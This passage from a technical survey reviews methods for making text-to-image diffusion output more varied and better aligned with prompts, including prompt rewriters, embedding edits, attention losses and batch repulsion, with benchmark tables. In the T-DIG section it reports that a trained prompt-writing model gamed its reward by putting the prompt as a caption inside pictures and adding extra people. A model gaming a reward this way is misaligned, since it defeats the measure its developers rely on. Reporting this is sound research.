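| NoiseQuery | One picture for each noise in the library | A search through stored features |
| CCS | None if the seed is known | None for a fixed angle, several batches for a chosen distance |
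| Pink noise | None | Almost none |
| DivIn, one update, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.025 seconds per picture, added to 0.754 |
| Harrington and colleagues, SDXL-Turbo | None | 0.345 seconds per iteration, or 52 seconds for 150 |
| Harrington and colleagues, FLUX.1 schnell | None | 1.09 seconds per iteration, or 87 seconds for 80 |
| MoNO | None | One or four iterations for each picture after the first |

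Waiting 52 seconds for four pictures largely cancels the speed advantage of a few-step model, but a user can stop much earlier. Starting from pink noise, Harrington and colleagues got more variety after six iterations, or about 2 seconds, than by selecting four pictures from 64 candidates, which took 11.2 seconds.

MoNO uses the network's first estimate of the finished picture instead of working through all the denoising steps, which made it 2.37 times faster. But each iteration still runs the network once and then calculates how to change the noise, which usually takes about twice as long as the run. Four iterations therefore take at least as long as 12 runs, while FLUX.2 [klein] needs only four runs to make the picture itself.

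DivIn, MoNO and the method of Harrington and colleagues also need access to the model's weights to calculate these changes. CCS and pink noise only need a way to supply the starting array, which an online service that accepts only a seed number doesn't provide. Users of such a service can still try recommended seeds if someone has tested seeds on that model. OpenAI's image service doesn't accept a seed, so its users can't do this either.

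## Rewriting the prompt and altering its encoding

Every text-to-image service accepts a prompt, even those that hide the seed and guidance scale. A prompt has no randomness of its own, but a program can send different words for each picture, so the prompt can provide variety as well as control. With an open model, a program can also change the numbers in the prompt encoding without changing the words.

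### One prompt, narrowed and widened

Suppose that the prompt "a cat on a windowsill" gives a ginger cat 70% of the time, a grey one 20% and a black one 10%. Applying the Vendi score to the colors gives about 2.2 effective colors. Adding the word "ginger" to the prompt reduces this to one. A user who wants more colors can write four prompts, for a ginger, a grey, a black and a white cat, and make one picture from each. If the model follows them, the set has four colors, including white, which the original prompt never produced.

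Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, give the general rule. If a program picks one of n prompts at random, the entropy of the pictures is

H = average entropy within each prompt + information the picture gives about which prompt produced it

The second term is at most log n, and it reaches log n when no two prompts can produce the same picture. If each of the four cat prompts still leaves two equally likely poses, the set has 2 × 4 = 8 effective combinations. Prompts for a "ginger", an "orange" and a "marmalade" cat would add almost nothing, because they would produce mostly the same pictures.

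Ruan and colleagues also measured how much adding detail to a prompt reduces the variety of the pictures. They wrote 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words and generated pictures from the whole prompt, its first three sentences and its first sentence alone, using six seeds for each. In all four models they tested, including Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the Vendi score fell as the prompt got longer. Much of that drop comes from the model following the prompt. But details that the prompt left open, such as a hairstyle or the background, also became more alike, so a long description of the cat may make the window vary less too.

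They argue that extra detail can't raise the entropy, but information theory guarantees this only on average. For example, if "an animal" nearly always gives a dog, "a rare animal" may well give a wider range of animals.

Leaving a detail out of the prompt doesn't reliably make it vary. *GRADE* (2024) tested 12 models and found at least one default value in 87% to 97% of single-prompt distributions. Asking for variety within a single prompt can also go wrong, because the prompt describes one picture. A participant in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* wanted the doctors to vary from picture to picture, but got a crowd of varied doctors in each one.

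### Early advice on wording

Much early advice about prompts came from artists' forums. Liu and Chilton (2022), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested some of it using 5,493 pictures generated by VQGAN+CLIP, an older system that repeatedly adjusts a picture until its CLIP vector is close to the prompt's.

In one experiment, Liu and Chilton compared nine phrasings of the same request, such as "an abstract painting of love" and "love in the style of abstract art", for 12 subjects and 12 styles. Two people with art backgrounds marked the pictures that were clearly better or worse than the rest. No phrasing stood out, so Liu and Chilton advise focusing on the subject and style words rather than the connecting words. They also advise trying three to nine seeds before judging a prompt.

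The finding about phrasing is weak. The two raters agreed on 71.3% of the pictures, but after correcting for chance their agreement was 0.0013 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so little agreement on which pictures stood out, the experiment was unlikely to detect a better phrasing. The advice also suits a system that depends on CLIP, which tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words. With a newer text encoder, the word "behind" may determine whether the cat or the curtain is in front.

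Ambiguous words caused clearer failures. Mola is both a Latin American textile art and a fish, and the prompt "man in the mola style" produced a bluish, fishlike man. "Action painting" sometimes produced a person in action. Newer models may render these terms correctly, but a user still can't tell from the words alone which meaning a model will depict.

### Programs that rewrite prompts

A language model can take over the rewording. Promptist, one of the first such programs, learned by reinforcement learning to rewrite prompts so that the pictures would score higher on an aesthetic measure. According to Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, it ended up adding similar phrases to the end of its prompts. Their alternative, PAG, trains a small language model, GPT-2, to choose each rewrite with a probability that depends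 on its reward:

p(rewrite) ∝ p₀(rewrite) · exp(r / β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the language model gave the rewrite before this training, r is the reward, and β controls how strongly the reward affects the choice. Suppose two rewrites are equally likely under p₀ and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.5, PAG should choose the first 55% of the time and the second 45%. A program that always chose the rewrite with the highest reward would never use the second.

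The formula can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from p₀ has the same ideal solution. Promptist's repetitive endings must come at least partly from how training works in practice. Without countermeasures, PAG's rewrites also became alike as training went on, and more and more of the network's units went inactive. Yun and colleagues countered this by periodically resetting a layer that plays no direct part in writing prompts, replaying successful rewrites, and giving the network feedback on unfinished prompts.

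PAG's reward also gives it little reason to stay close to the user's request. The part of the reward that measures relevance is

min(20 · cos(prompt, picture) − 5.6, 0)

where the cosine comes from CLIP. The penalty disappears once the cosine reaches 0.28, so any rewrite above that level is free to pursue beauty.

### Moving the encoding

A user can replace "cloudy" with "overcast" in a prompt but can't reliably get a sky 30% of the way between them by asking for it. The prompt's encoding, however, consists of numbers, which a program can change by any amount. In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, Deckers, Peters and Potthast observed that small changes to the encoding make small changes to the picture, and they built three tools that use this without changing the image model's weights.

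The first tool raises a score that a program can calculate from the picture, such as sharpness or aesthetic quality. It looks for

C* = the encoding C that gives the highest m(G(C, x))

where G is the image model, x is the starting noise and m is the score. It starts from the encoding of the user's prompt and takes small steps in the direction that improves m. In one test, Deckers and colleagues improved the aesthetic score of a prompt using a single seed, and the new encoding also tended to score higher with 65 different seeds. But a program that goes on too long can produce a picture that no longer fits the prompt, and optimizing sharpness eventually causes artifacts. They therefore recommend letting the user watch and decide when to stop.

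The second tool is for people who can't express what they want as a score. The program encodes random strings of characters, moves the current encoding slightly towards each of their encodings, and keeps a set of results that are far apart. It then moves these part of the way back towards the original prompt to keep its meaning. The user sees five pictures, picks one, and sets how far to move towards it.

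To move from encoding A to encoding B, the program uses

C(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) · A + sin(αθ) · B] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between A and B, and α runs from 0 to 1. As with starting noise, a plain average would be too short, and Stable Diffusion gives corrupted pictures when the length is too far from normal.

Eight people each did 20 rounds with this tool and 20 with ordinary prompting. They found the tool less tedious, and six preferred the picture they had made with it. If people had no real preference, six or more of the eight would still choose the tool's picture about 14% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The preferences also changed when Deckers and colleagues made new pictures with another seed. People had apparently found an encoding that worked well with one particular starting noise, which is less useful than finding a better description. The tool seemed most helpful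 to people without a definite picture in mind, as one would expect, because its suggestions point in random directions.

The third tool lets a user try to keep a feature that appeared by chance. Suppose the prompt "Single Color Ball" happens to give a blue ball, and the user wants that ball from every seed. The program searches for an encoding that produces the same picture from other starting noises. It begins with the noise that produced the original picture and gradually mixes in random noise, correcting the encoding as it goes. In a simplified test, the encoding could move only along the line between the encodings of "Single Color Ball" and "Blue Single Color Ball", and it moved towards the second.

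A user could type "blue", so the tool would be more valuable for qualities that are hard to name. But when the program could change the whole encoding, it found only the general direction, and it was especially imprecise with complex prompts. If the tool worked perfectly, every seed would give the same picture, a diversity collapse that the user had chosen.

### Spreading encodings around one meaning

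A program can also use changes to the encoding to make pictures differ. Ruan and colleagues do this without any training or optimization in a method called PromptMoG. It places about 50 points around the prompt's encoding e, all equally far from e and from one another. For each picture it picks one of these points at random, adds a little noise, and gives the result to the image model. The distance from e is

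|e| · √(2(1 − s))

where s is the cosine similarity to the original that the program aims for. At s = 0.9 this is about 45% of the encoding's own length. The method raised variety for long prompts in all four of the models they tested. But the points form a geometric pattern that has nothing to do with meaning, so a user can't know whether the next picture will differ in its lighting or its furniture.

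Meng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *TPSO*, make their changes one stage earlier. CLIP's text encoder first looks up a fixed vector for each token and then works out how the tokens affect one another. It also produces a single vector, v, that summarizes the whole prompt. TPSO adds a small offset to every token's vector, which gives a variant of the prompt with its own summary v′. It makes several variants and adjusts their offsets to minimize

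Σ |cos(v, v′ᵢ) − κ| + λ · average of cos(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ)

The first term holds every variant at a chosen similarity κ to the original, usually 0.8. The second, weighted by λ, pushes the variants away from one another.

The first term limits how far each variant drifts from the original, and it also creates most of the variety. Because κ is 0.8 rather than 1, the term pushes each variant away from the original until their similarity falls to 0.8. Two variants that move in unrelated directions then have a similarity of 0.8² = 0.64 to each other. In a test with 1,000 captions and ten pictures for each, the Vendi score was 1.98 with tiny random offsets and no optimization, 6.65 with the first term alone, and 7.13 with both terms. With only the second term, the score reached 9.21, but the pictures drifted away from their captions, and the CLIP similarity (multiplied by 100) fell to 28.5, compared with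 31.0 for the full method.

TPSO uses the variants only during the first 40% of the denoising steps and fades back to the original encoding over that stretch, so the variants mostly affect the layout. Meng and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling on 5,000 captions, again with ten pictures for each:

| Model | Vendi score, ordinary / TPSO | CLIP similarity × 100, ordinary / TPSO | Precision, ordinary / TPSO |
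|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.56 / 6.71 | 31.70 / 31.10 | 0.610 / 0.608 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.24 / 7.30 | 31.88 / 31.10 | 0.599 / 0.571 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.83 / 7.01 | 32.07 / 31.93 | 0.645 / 0.576 |

Generation took 3.6% to 8.9% longer. The newest model had collapsed the most and also gained the most. CADS, which adds fading noise to the encoding, raised that model's Vendi score only to 4.36.

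It is harder to tell how well the pictures kept their meaning, because the alignment score comes from CLIP, which the method also uses to preserve meaning. A variant of "three ginger kittens and two grey kittens" could have the right similarity score but produce kittens in the wrong numbers or colours. The Vendi scores may overstate variety, since they rest on features from a network built to detect copied pictures, which could count two pictures as different when a user would see the same idea twice. Many recent models use a language model as their text encoder, so TPSO would need a substitute for CLIP's summary vector to work with them.

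### Letting the user choose what varies

PromptMoG and TPSO make pictures differ without accounting for which differences the user wants. Someone illustrating a story about a ginger cat may want the room to change from picture to picture while the cat stays the same.

*PromptMap* lets the user mark parts of the prompt as dimensions, such as subject and style, and list values for each. It then shows the pictures for the combinations in a grid, which makes it easy to see how a change of wording affects the picture and which combinations are still untried. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Three dimensions with five values each make 125 prompts.

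Varif.ai avoids this by sampling. The user names an attribute, such as the color of a car, and a language model suggests labels for it. CLIP assigns a label to each existing picture, and the program shows the counts as a bar chart. The user then drags the bars to the proportions they want. For each new picture, the program draws one label per attribute at random, using those proportions as probabilities, and adds the labels to the prompt. A request for 50% red cars is met only on average. Even if the model follows every prompt, ten pictures will contain exactly five red cars about a quarter of the time.

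In a study with 20 people, the pictures made with Varif.ai had a spread of 0.65, compared with 0.45 for a version with only a prompt box and 0.35 for pictures from the initial prompt. Spread is roughly the distance from the average picture to the outlying ones, measured with CLIP. When the instructions named the attributes to vary, the spread rose to 0.80. So people got more variety partly because someone told them what could vary. One participant, for example, hadn't thought of changing the background in pictures of doctors.

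By this measure, prompts rewritten automatically by GPT-4o and Promptist produced more varied pictures than most participants' prompts did. But they were worse at evenly covering the attributes that participants cared about, particularly for the doctors, where those attributes were often social.

Varif.ai treats attributes as independent, so one participant couldn't ask for places that were crowded by day and empty at night. The labels could also apply to the wrong part of the image. When a participant asked for vibrant colors, the background changed instead of the frogs, and CLIP still counted most of the frogs as green, perhaps because of the grass.

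### How T-DIG works

*T-DIG* lets users describe in ordinary language how a set of pictures should vary. The user types a prompt and first sees pictures made from it with independent seeds. If these are too alike, the user types what should vary, which the paper calls an axis, or picks an axis the program suggests. An axis can be as broad as "artistic style" or as narrow as the arrangement of people around a table. The user also chooses how many pictures to make, how strongly they should vary, and whether to make new pictures or edit the current ones. A language model then writes a separate prompt or editing instruction for each picture, and the frozen image model uses these to make or edit the pictures. The user can accept the results or repeat the process with a different axis.

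The language model is a version of Qwen3.5 with a LoRA trained for this job. The strength slider sets the LoRA's multiplier. The program still works at zero, because the base model gets the same instructions to vary only the axis and keep everything the original prompt specifies.

Training uses the group method described earlier for Flow-GRPO, but it changes the language model and leaves the image model alone. For each request the language model writes eight sets of four prompts, the image model draws them all, and sets with an above-average reward become more likely. The reward for a set is

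reward = D − 2 · A − 0.1 · L − 0.05 · P

D measures variety along the axis. It comes from TPIPS, a model that judges how similar two pictures are in a respect that the user names in words, such as pose or lighting. The program calculates a Vendi score from these similarities and rescales it:

D = (Vendi score − 1) / (number of pictures − 1)

Four identical pictures score 0, and four with nothing in common along the axis score 1.

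A measures how far, on average, the pictures' VQAScores for the original prompt fall below the level that the plain prompt reaches. Pictures above that level add nothing to A. An average shortfall of 0.05 is penalized as much as a 0.10 drop in D. L penalizes prompts that add more than 20 words to the original, and P penalizes pictures that score lower than usual with a reward model, HPSv3.

An experiment on FLUX.2 [klein] shows why the penalties are needed. With D as the only reward, the variety score reached 0.617 but the VQAScore fell to 0.228, so the pictures had little to do with the prompt. Adding A restored alignment, but the prompts grew to an average of 123 words. Adding L cut the average to 34 words, but the language model began requesting the original prompt as a caption inside the picture, which raises VQAScore and spoils the image. Adding P stopped this, and the final version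 scored 0.454 for variety and 0.849 for VQAScore. Longer training still produced new ways to exploit the reward, such as adding extra people.

All four pictures in a set start from the same noise, and so do all eight sets for a request. If each had its own noise, favorable noise could make a poor set of prompts look good. With shared noise, any difference in reward comes from the words. T-DIG also uses shared noise when it makes pictures for users, which helps keep the rest of the scene the same while the axis changes.

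T-DIG keeps the image model frozen but still requires training. Each of the 800 training steps generates 256 images, about 205,000 in total for each image model.

### How much T-DIG gained

For a test set, 58 people each made five sets of pictures with the tool, using one of four open models. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 405 prompts with the axis that the person asked for. These are the results for Qwen-Image with sets of four pictures:

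| Method | Variety along the axis (D) | VQAScore | Variety by DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent seeds | 0.124 | 0.889 | 0.194 |
| Group inference | 0.168 | 0.885 | 0.263 |
| PAG | 0.218 | 0.725 | 0.326 |
| T-DIG's language model, untrained | 0.268 | 0.859 | 0.300 |
| CADS | 0.293 | 0.808 | 0.540 |
| T-DIG | 0.379 | 0.859 | 0.452 |

Group inference makes 128 candidates and selects four. T-DIG gave about three times as much variety along the axis as independent seeds, and its VQAScore was 0.03 lower. The Vendi score for the set of four rose from about 1.4 effective pictures to 2.1, still well short of four.

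Giving an ordinary language model the axis and clear instructions, without any training, produced more than half of the gain. Training produced the rest without lowering VQAScore further.

T-DIG was trained to maximize D, the main measure of success, and none of the competing methods received the axis, so T-DIG's lead on D was to be expected. CADS ranks first on DreamSim, which ignores the axis and was not part of the training reward. CADS changed the images more overall, but less of the change was of the kind the user had asked for, and it lost more alignment. PAG's low VQAScore may partly reflect its weak relevance penalty, but its developers trained it for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so using it with Qwen-Image may also have lowered its score.

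The reliability of D depends on TPIPS, which *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) trained on human comparisons covering 260,000 combinations of pictures and aspects. In a small outside check by *World Editing* (2026), nine people judged whether 40 generated textures matched a game's art style. TPIPS ranked a matching texture above a mismatched one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Game textures are an unusual case, but the result suggests T-DIG's scores for artistic style are rough.

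A fairer comparison omits the axis and considers only overall variety. On 250 ordinary captions, again with Qwen-Image, T-DIG at full strength raised a DINO-based variety score by 0.39 and lowered VQAScore by at most about 0.02. CADS raised variety by 0.32 to 0.37 and lowered VQAScore by 0.08 to 0.11. DINO wasn't part of the reward, so this is good evidence that rewriting adds variety with less loss of alignment than CADS does.

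The skill also carried over to closed models. On 50 test prompts for GPT Image 2, the language model trained with Qwen-Image raised D by 0.27, compared with 0.19 when GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts from the same instructions. VQAScore fell by 0.02 and HPSv3 by 9%. A user of a closed service can therefore get about 70% of the gain in D by asking a general language model for four prompts that differ in a stated way.

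### What people thought of the results

The problem with D doesn't affect the human ratings. Raters saw the prompt, the axis and two sets of pictures side by side. One set came from T-DIG at half strength, where D was 0.367 on Qwen-Image. A majority of raters found T-DIG's set more varied along the axis in 64% to 96% of cases, depending on the comparison.

A stricter test required them to find T-DIG's images both more varied and at least as well aligned with the prompt. For Qwen-Image, T-DIG passed in 68% of cases against independent seeds, 76% against group inference, 81% against CADS and 58% against its own untrained language model. Each figure rests on only about 25 cases, because about 100 requests for each image model were divided among four comparisons. Across the four image models, the result against the untrained version ranged from 48% to 58%. Since ties count as failures, this still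 favors training, but the benefit looks smaller than it does in the automatic score.

Users rated the variety of the pictures 3.95 out of 5 and their alignment 4.09. About half complained about the strength slider, which one described as "either very subtle and fine or outrageous". Others found that strong variation removed things they had asked for. One asked for an alien on a cloud, unnoticed by the people below, and lost both details. Sometimes the pictures varied too narrowly, as when a request for different styles of yukata, a light kimono, produced the same style in different colors.

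In the most frequent failures, people asked for a new camera angle or distance and got the same view again. The paper attributes this to the limits of the image models, but the shared starting noise may contribute, since noise largely determines the layout. Giving each picture its own noise would be an easy way to test this, but the setting might then change along with the angle.

### What words cannot specify

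Some requests fail even when the wording is clear. A T-DIG participant asked for a clock with the numbers 1 to 24 and got only clocks with 12 numbers. Another wanted four female dancers and one male, and at least one picture always had the wrong number of women.

Other requests are hard to put into words. Deckers and colleagues mention style, aesthetic qualities and small details, and participants in the Varif.ai study had trouble with layout and composition. Pointing to where the cat should sit is much easier than describing the place. A longer prompt might specify the place, but it also tends to reduce variety in things the user wanted to leave open.

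Even a well-chosen word can leave it unclear what should change and what should stay the same. One participant who asked T-DIG for different animals thought this implied different sizes and poses too. Another asked for different expressions and clothes and was annoyed when the hair color also changed. A prompt could state these expectations, but people often notice what they wanted to keep only after it has changed.

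T-DIG's users most often asked for a way to choose one picture and vary it. That picture would fix the cat's position, the light and many other details the user had never described, so the user would only have to describe the change. T-DIG can edit existing pictures, but it edits the whole set at once, and some participants found that artifacts built up with each round.

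## Intervening while the picture is being formed

Rewording can't do much when the prompt is already clear. Stable Diffusion 1.4 may draw only one of the animals in "a photo of a bear and a bird", though the prompt could hardly be plainer. But the missing animal can be detectable from the network's internal values long before the picture is finished, early enough to correct the problem. A program that runs the sampler step by step can make such corrections, and can also make several unfinished pictures differ more if they are becoming too alike.

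Most of these methods follow a common scheme. At some of the denoising steps, the program estimates the finished picture as x(σ) − σ · v, or it reads the network's features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. It then computes a loss L, which is high when something is wrong, and shifts the latent to reduce it:

x_new = x − s · ∇L

The gradient ∇L shows how each entry of the latent affects the loss, and s sets the size of the shift. The sampler then continues from x_new. Some methods shift the features or the prompt encoding instead of the latent.

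Finding the gradient usually requires calculating backwards through the network, which takes about twice as long as running it forwards and uses extra memory. The early steps settle the layout, but the estimates are poorest then. Later estimates are better, but few steps remain to correct any errors a shift introduces. At any stage, too large a shift can produce a latent unlike those the network was trained on.

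### Making sure every object appears

The best-known corrections use cross-attention, the part of the network that connects the picture to the words. Each region of the unfinished picture has a vector q, and each token of the prompt has a vector k. The weight that a region gives to a token is

weight = exp(q · k / √d) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights for "bird" in all regions form a coarse map of where that word affects the picture. If the map is weak everywhere, the picture will probably lack a bird. If the maps of two animals overlap, the model may blend them, as when Stable Diffusion 3 gave a dog the features of a giraffe.

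*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) introduced a loss that looks for the most neglected object:

L₁ = the largest value of (1 − peak of the map) among the object words

If the map for "bear" peaks at 0.8 and the map for "bird" at 0.3, the two values are 0.2 and 0.7. The loss is 0.7, and the shift strengthens the bird. Later methods added a second loss for overlap. For two maps M and N it is

L₂ = Σ min(M, N) / Σ (M + N)

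which is 0 if the maps have no region in common and ½ if they are identical.

Repeated shifts can push the latent too far and give garish or distorted pictures. Grimal, Soumm and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, therefore adjust a rough picture behind the latent rather than the latent itself. At one fairly early noise level, they write the latent as

x(σ) = (1 − σ) · μ + σ · ε

This is the mixture used in training, except that an adjustable coarse picture μ replaces the real one. They prove that at high noise levels the latents that fit a prompt roughly follow a bell curve of this form, centered on the prompt's average picture.

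The program first denoises ordinary starting noise down to the chosen level, estimates the finished picture, and sets μ to the estimate's average color. It then draws new noise, mixes it with μ, computes the average of L₁ and L₂, and adjusts μ to reduce that average. It does this 50 times. Because the noise is different each time, μ can't be fitted to the accidents of one noise array and has to contain broad shapes that work with many. After each adjustment, the program reduces μ's contrast if it exceeds that of the first estimate. Finally, it mixes μ with noise once more and lets the sampler finish.

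Grimal and colleagues tested SAGA with 300 prompts for each number of objects and 16 pictures per prompt. An object detector checked whether everything in the prompt appeared. These are the percentages of successful pictures:

| Model and method | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 45.4 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| with Attend-and-Excite | 71.4 | 32.0 | 10.1 |
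| with SAGA | 74.7 | 32.3 | 6.8 |
| with SAGA and further shifts at later steps | 85.5 | 50.7 | 17.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 84.3 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| with SAGA | 87.0 | 80.0 | 63.2 |

If objects went missing independently, Stable Diffusion 3's 84.3% for two objects would imply about 71% for four. The actual figure is 32.2%, which suggests that objects crowd each other out, the problem these losses address. With SAGA, the same calculation gives 76%, much closer to the measured 63.2%.

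In a study with 37 participants, people judged that 73% of the SAGA pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 matched the caption, compared with 51% of the ordinary ones. On GenEval, a broader test that also covers colors, counts and positions, SAGA on Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest overall score in a comparison with models such as SDXL, DALL-E 2 and Janus. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version with further shifts beat other models of similar size. The comparison leaves out newer models such as Qwen-Image.

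The losses can't correct the number of kittens on the birthday card, though, because one strong peak for "kittens" satisfies L₁ whether the picture has two or the requested five. Neither loss connects "ginger" with the right animals. SAGA also relies entirely on what the model has learned, so it can't add an object that the model can't draw.

It also takes a lot of computation. Fifty adjustments, each with a forward and a backward calculation, could take as long as 150 runs of the network. An ordinary picture from Stable Diffusion 3 takes 56 runs, two for each of 28 steps with guidance. One μ can be reused for many pictures of the same prompt, which would reduce the computation per picture. But pictures that share a coarse layout might well look alike, and Grimal and colleagues used a separate μ for each picture to keep them diverse.

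### Using an outside model as the judge

The loss doesn't have to come from the model's own attention. A program can decode the estimated picture, show it to an object detector, a classifier or a reward model, and calculate backwards from that model's score to the latent. For a classifier, the shift is

x_new = x + s · ∇ log p(label | estimated picture)

This makes it possible to steer towards anything that some existing network can recognize, including things that are hard to put into words.

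Early on, the estimate is a blurred average, but the classifier learned from sharp pictures, so its gradient may be faint or point in a useless direction. The outside model may also respond to changes that the image model interprets differently. In Grimal and colleagues' tests with boxes marking where two objects should go, Stable Diffusion 1.4 guided by an outside model included both objects in 38.3% of its pictures, compared with 45.4% without boxes or guidance, although VQAScore rose from 61.3 to 66.0. SAGA, using the same boxes, included both objects in 75.1%.

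*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) presents a method that calculates no gradients during sampling. It prepares two corrections in advance from labeled examples of the target, such as photographs of one kind of bird.

The first correction is for high noise levels. It uses a simple statistical denoiser that treats pictures as a bell curve. Along one direction of variation, with mean m and variance ν, the denoiser is

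D(x) = m + ν / (ν + r²) · (x − m)

where r is the ratio of noise to picture in the latent and x is the latent rescaled so that the picture part has its full strength. The program computes D once with the statistics of the target examples and once with those of all pictures, and uses the difference as a push. When r is very large, this is just the difference between the two average pictures.

The second correction works at medium and low noise levels, where the network's features distinguish the target from other things. The program learns the feature direction that separates them and adds a multiple of it during sampling. One direction is enough because the useful directions at these noise levels turned out to be similar.

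On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, 96.6% of the results belonged to the intended class. A leading method based on a ready-made classifier reached 77.1% and took 16 times as long per picture. FID was also better, at 41.4 against 73.9. The speed comparison leaves out the preparation, and the method isn't strictly training-free because it has to learn a direction for every new target. Most of the tests used models that don't take prompts, but Wang and colleagues also used the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to control depth of field, which prompts don't control reliably.

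A program can also use an outside score without shifting anything, by dropping weak candidates partway through, as Feynman–Kac steering does.

### Pushing pictures apart

Suppose that a prompt allows five equally likely kinds of picture. Five independent pictures will show only 5 · (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 3.4, of these kinds on average, because some come up more than once. Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, reduce such repetition by forming the pictures together and making them repel each other. For two pictures, a common measure of their similarity is

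k = exp(−|x₁ − x₂|² / γ)

where γ sets the distance at which pictures stop counting as similar. Reducing k shifts the first picture by

s · (2/γ) · (x₁ − x₂) · exp(−|x₁ − x₂|² / γ)

and the second by the same amount in the opposite direction. With γ and s both equal to 1, the push is 0.20 at a distance of 0.1, 0.86 at 0.7 and 0.07 at 2. Pictures that are already far apart hardly affect each other, but neither do near-duplicates, so γ has to suit the distances that occur in practice. In a larger batch, each picture receives the sum of the pushes from all the others.

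Corso and colleagues made batches of four pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at guidance scales from 6 to 10. At the same CLIPScore, the pictures in a batch were usually less alike than pictures generated independently. The method worked better when it measured distance between DINO features rather than between latents. It also worked better than lowering the guidance scale within that range.

Tests by developers of rival methods have been less favorable. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* found that on FLUX.1-dev, variety rose modestly while generation time nearly doubled. *Breaking the Lock-in* reports that for batches of four on Stable Diffusion 3, the time per picture rose from 1.96 to 9.40 seconds and memory use from 33.4 to 49.4 GB. In the same paper's test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, particle guidance lowered the Vendi score from 2.29 to 1.95. Developers have little reason to tune rival methods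 well, but the extra time is hard to avoid when the program has to compare features at every step.

*Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya, 2026) explains why repulsion can also cause artifacts. The push depends on where the other pictures are and does not favor plausible pictures, so it can move a picture away from anything the model would normally generate, even when the batch was already varied enough.

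Their method, EDDY, replaces the push with a sideways motion, like stirring a liquid so that every drop moves but the amount in each place stays the same. They prove that if the pictures start from independent noises, this motion leaves the distribution of each picture unchanged. But the pictures then also stay independent, so the batch gains no variety. EDDY therefore subtracts the batch's average noise from each starting noise and rescales the results to the usual spread. With two pictures, this makes the noises exact opposites. Once the noises are related, the motion can add variety, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

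At equal variety, EDDY gave better image quality and CLIPScores than particle guidance on FLUX.1-dev, SDXL and the base version of FLUX.2 [klein]. It increased generation time by about 14% on FLUX.1-dev and 10% on FLUX.2, and by 6 seconds on SDXL. Some FLUX.1-dev pictures were slightly blurred. Part of the variety came from the sampler's coarse steps, so the variety might shrink with more steps.

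### Spreading the features

*Don't Settle at the Mode!* applies the push inside the network. It started from a test on FLUX.1-dev, where adding random noise to the latents corrupted the pictures, but adding it to the features after an early block made the pictures more varied with only mild artifacts.

The method, feature self-guidance, replaces the random noise with a deliberate spread. FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks. After the second one, the program compares the features h of all the pictures in the batch and minimizes

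G = log(average of exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) / 0.5) over pairs of pictures)

The exponential makes the most similar pairs count most. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 has about 2.2 times the weight of a pair with 0.5. After 30 small adjustments, the program runs the spread features through the same block again, which tends to bring them back towards values the network can use. It then mixes the two versions, with 40% from the second pass and 60% from the first. A higher share from the second pass keeps the pictures closer to the prompt but makes them less varied. The program does all this only while the noise level is between 1 and 0.8.

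The calculation is fast because G depends directly on the features being changed, so the program never has to calculate backwards through the network. These are the results for eight pictures per GenEval prompt, with the CLIP similarity multiplied by 100:

| Model and method | DreamSim distance | Vendi score (maximum 8) | CLIP similarity | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.27 | 2.77 | 32.43 | 1.59 |
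| with particle guidance | 0.31 | 3.16 | 32.22 | 2.94 |
| with random noise in the features | 0.33 | 3.56 | 31.74 | 1.59 |
| with feature self-guidance | 0.40 | 3.57 | 32.05 | 1.70 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, four steps | 0.19 | 2.14 | 33.78 | 0.14 |
| with particle guidance | 0.22 | 2.36 | 33.71 | 0.45 |
| with feature self-guidance | 0.26 | 2.73 | 33.27 | 0.16 |

The method added clearly more variety than particle guidance and took much less time, but it lost slightly more alignment. Its scores from the reward model PickScore were also somewhat lower, at 22.92 against 23.37 on FLUX.1-dev. Random noise matched the deliberate spread on the Vendi score, but the spread was better on DreamSim and alignment.

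The gain depends on the model. On Qwen-Image, the DreamSim distance rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. Some comparisons with rival methods are also doubtful. In these tests, CADS reduced FLUX.2 [klein]'s CLIP similarity to 19.01, but Shi and colleagues measured the equivalent of 32.3 for CADS on the same model, so the settings used here were probably unsuitable.

### Weakening what all seeds share

Feature self-guidance has to compare pictures with one another, so it can't help someone who makes them one at a time. DAVE, the method in *Breaking the Lock-in*, handles each picture separately. It is based on an analysis of where the seeds stop affecting the picture.

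A block's features contain one vector for each position in the picture. Their average over all positions, μ, describes the picture as a whole but not where things are in it. In Stable Diffusion 3, this average was almost the same across 100 seeds in the first steps, with a similarity of 0.975. The similarity fell to 0.893 in the middle and 0.756 near the end. Early on, the average also accounted for about half of the features' total strength.

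This is what one would expect from a network that predicts averages under heavy noise. Details that could appear anywhere in the picture cancel out, and what remains is common to every seed. *Breaking the Lock-in* argues that this common part pulls the pictures towards the same layout. DAVE weakens it:

h_new = α · μ + (h − μ)

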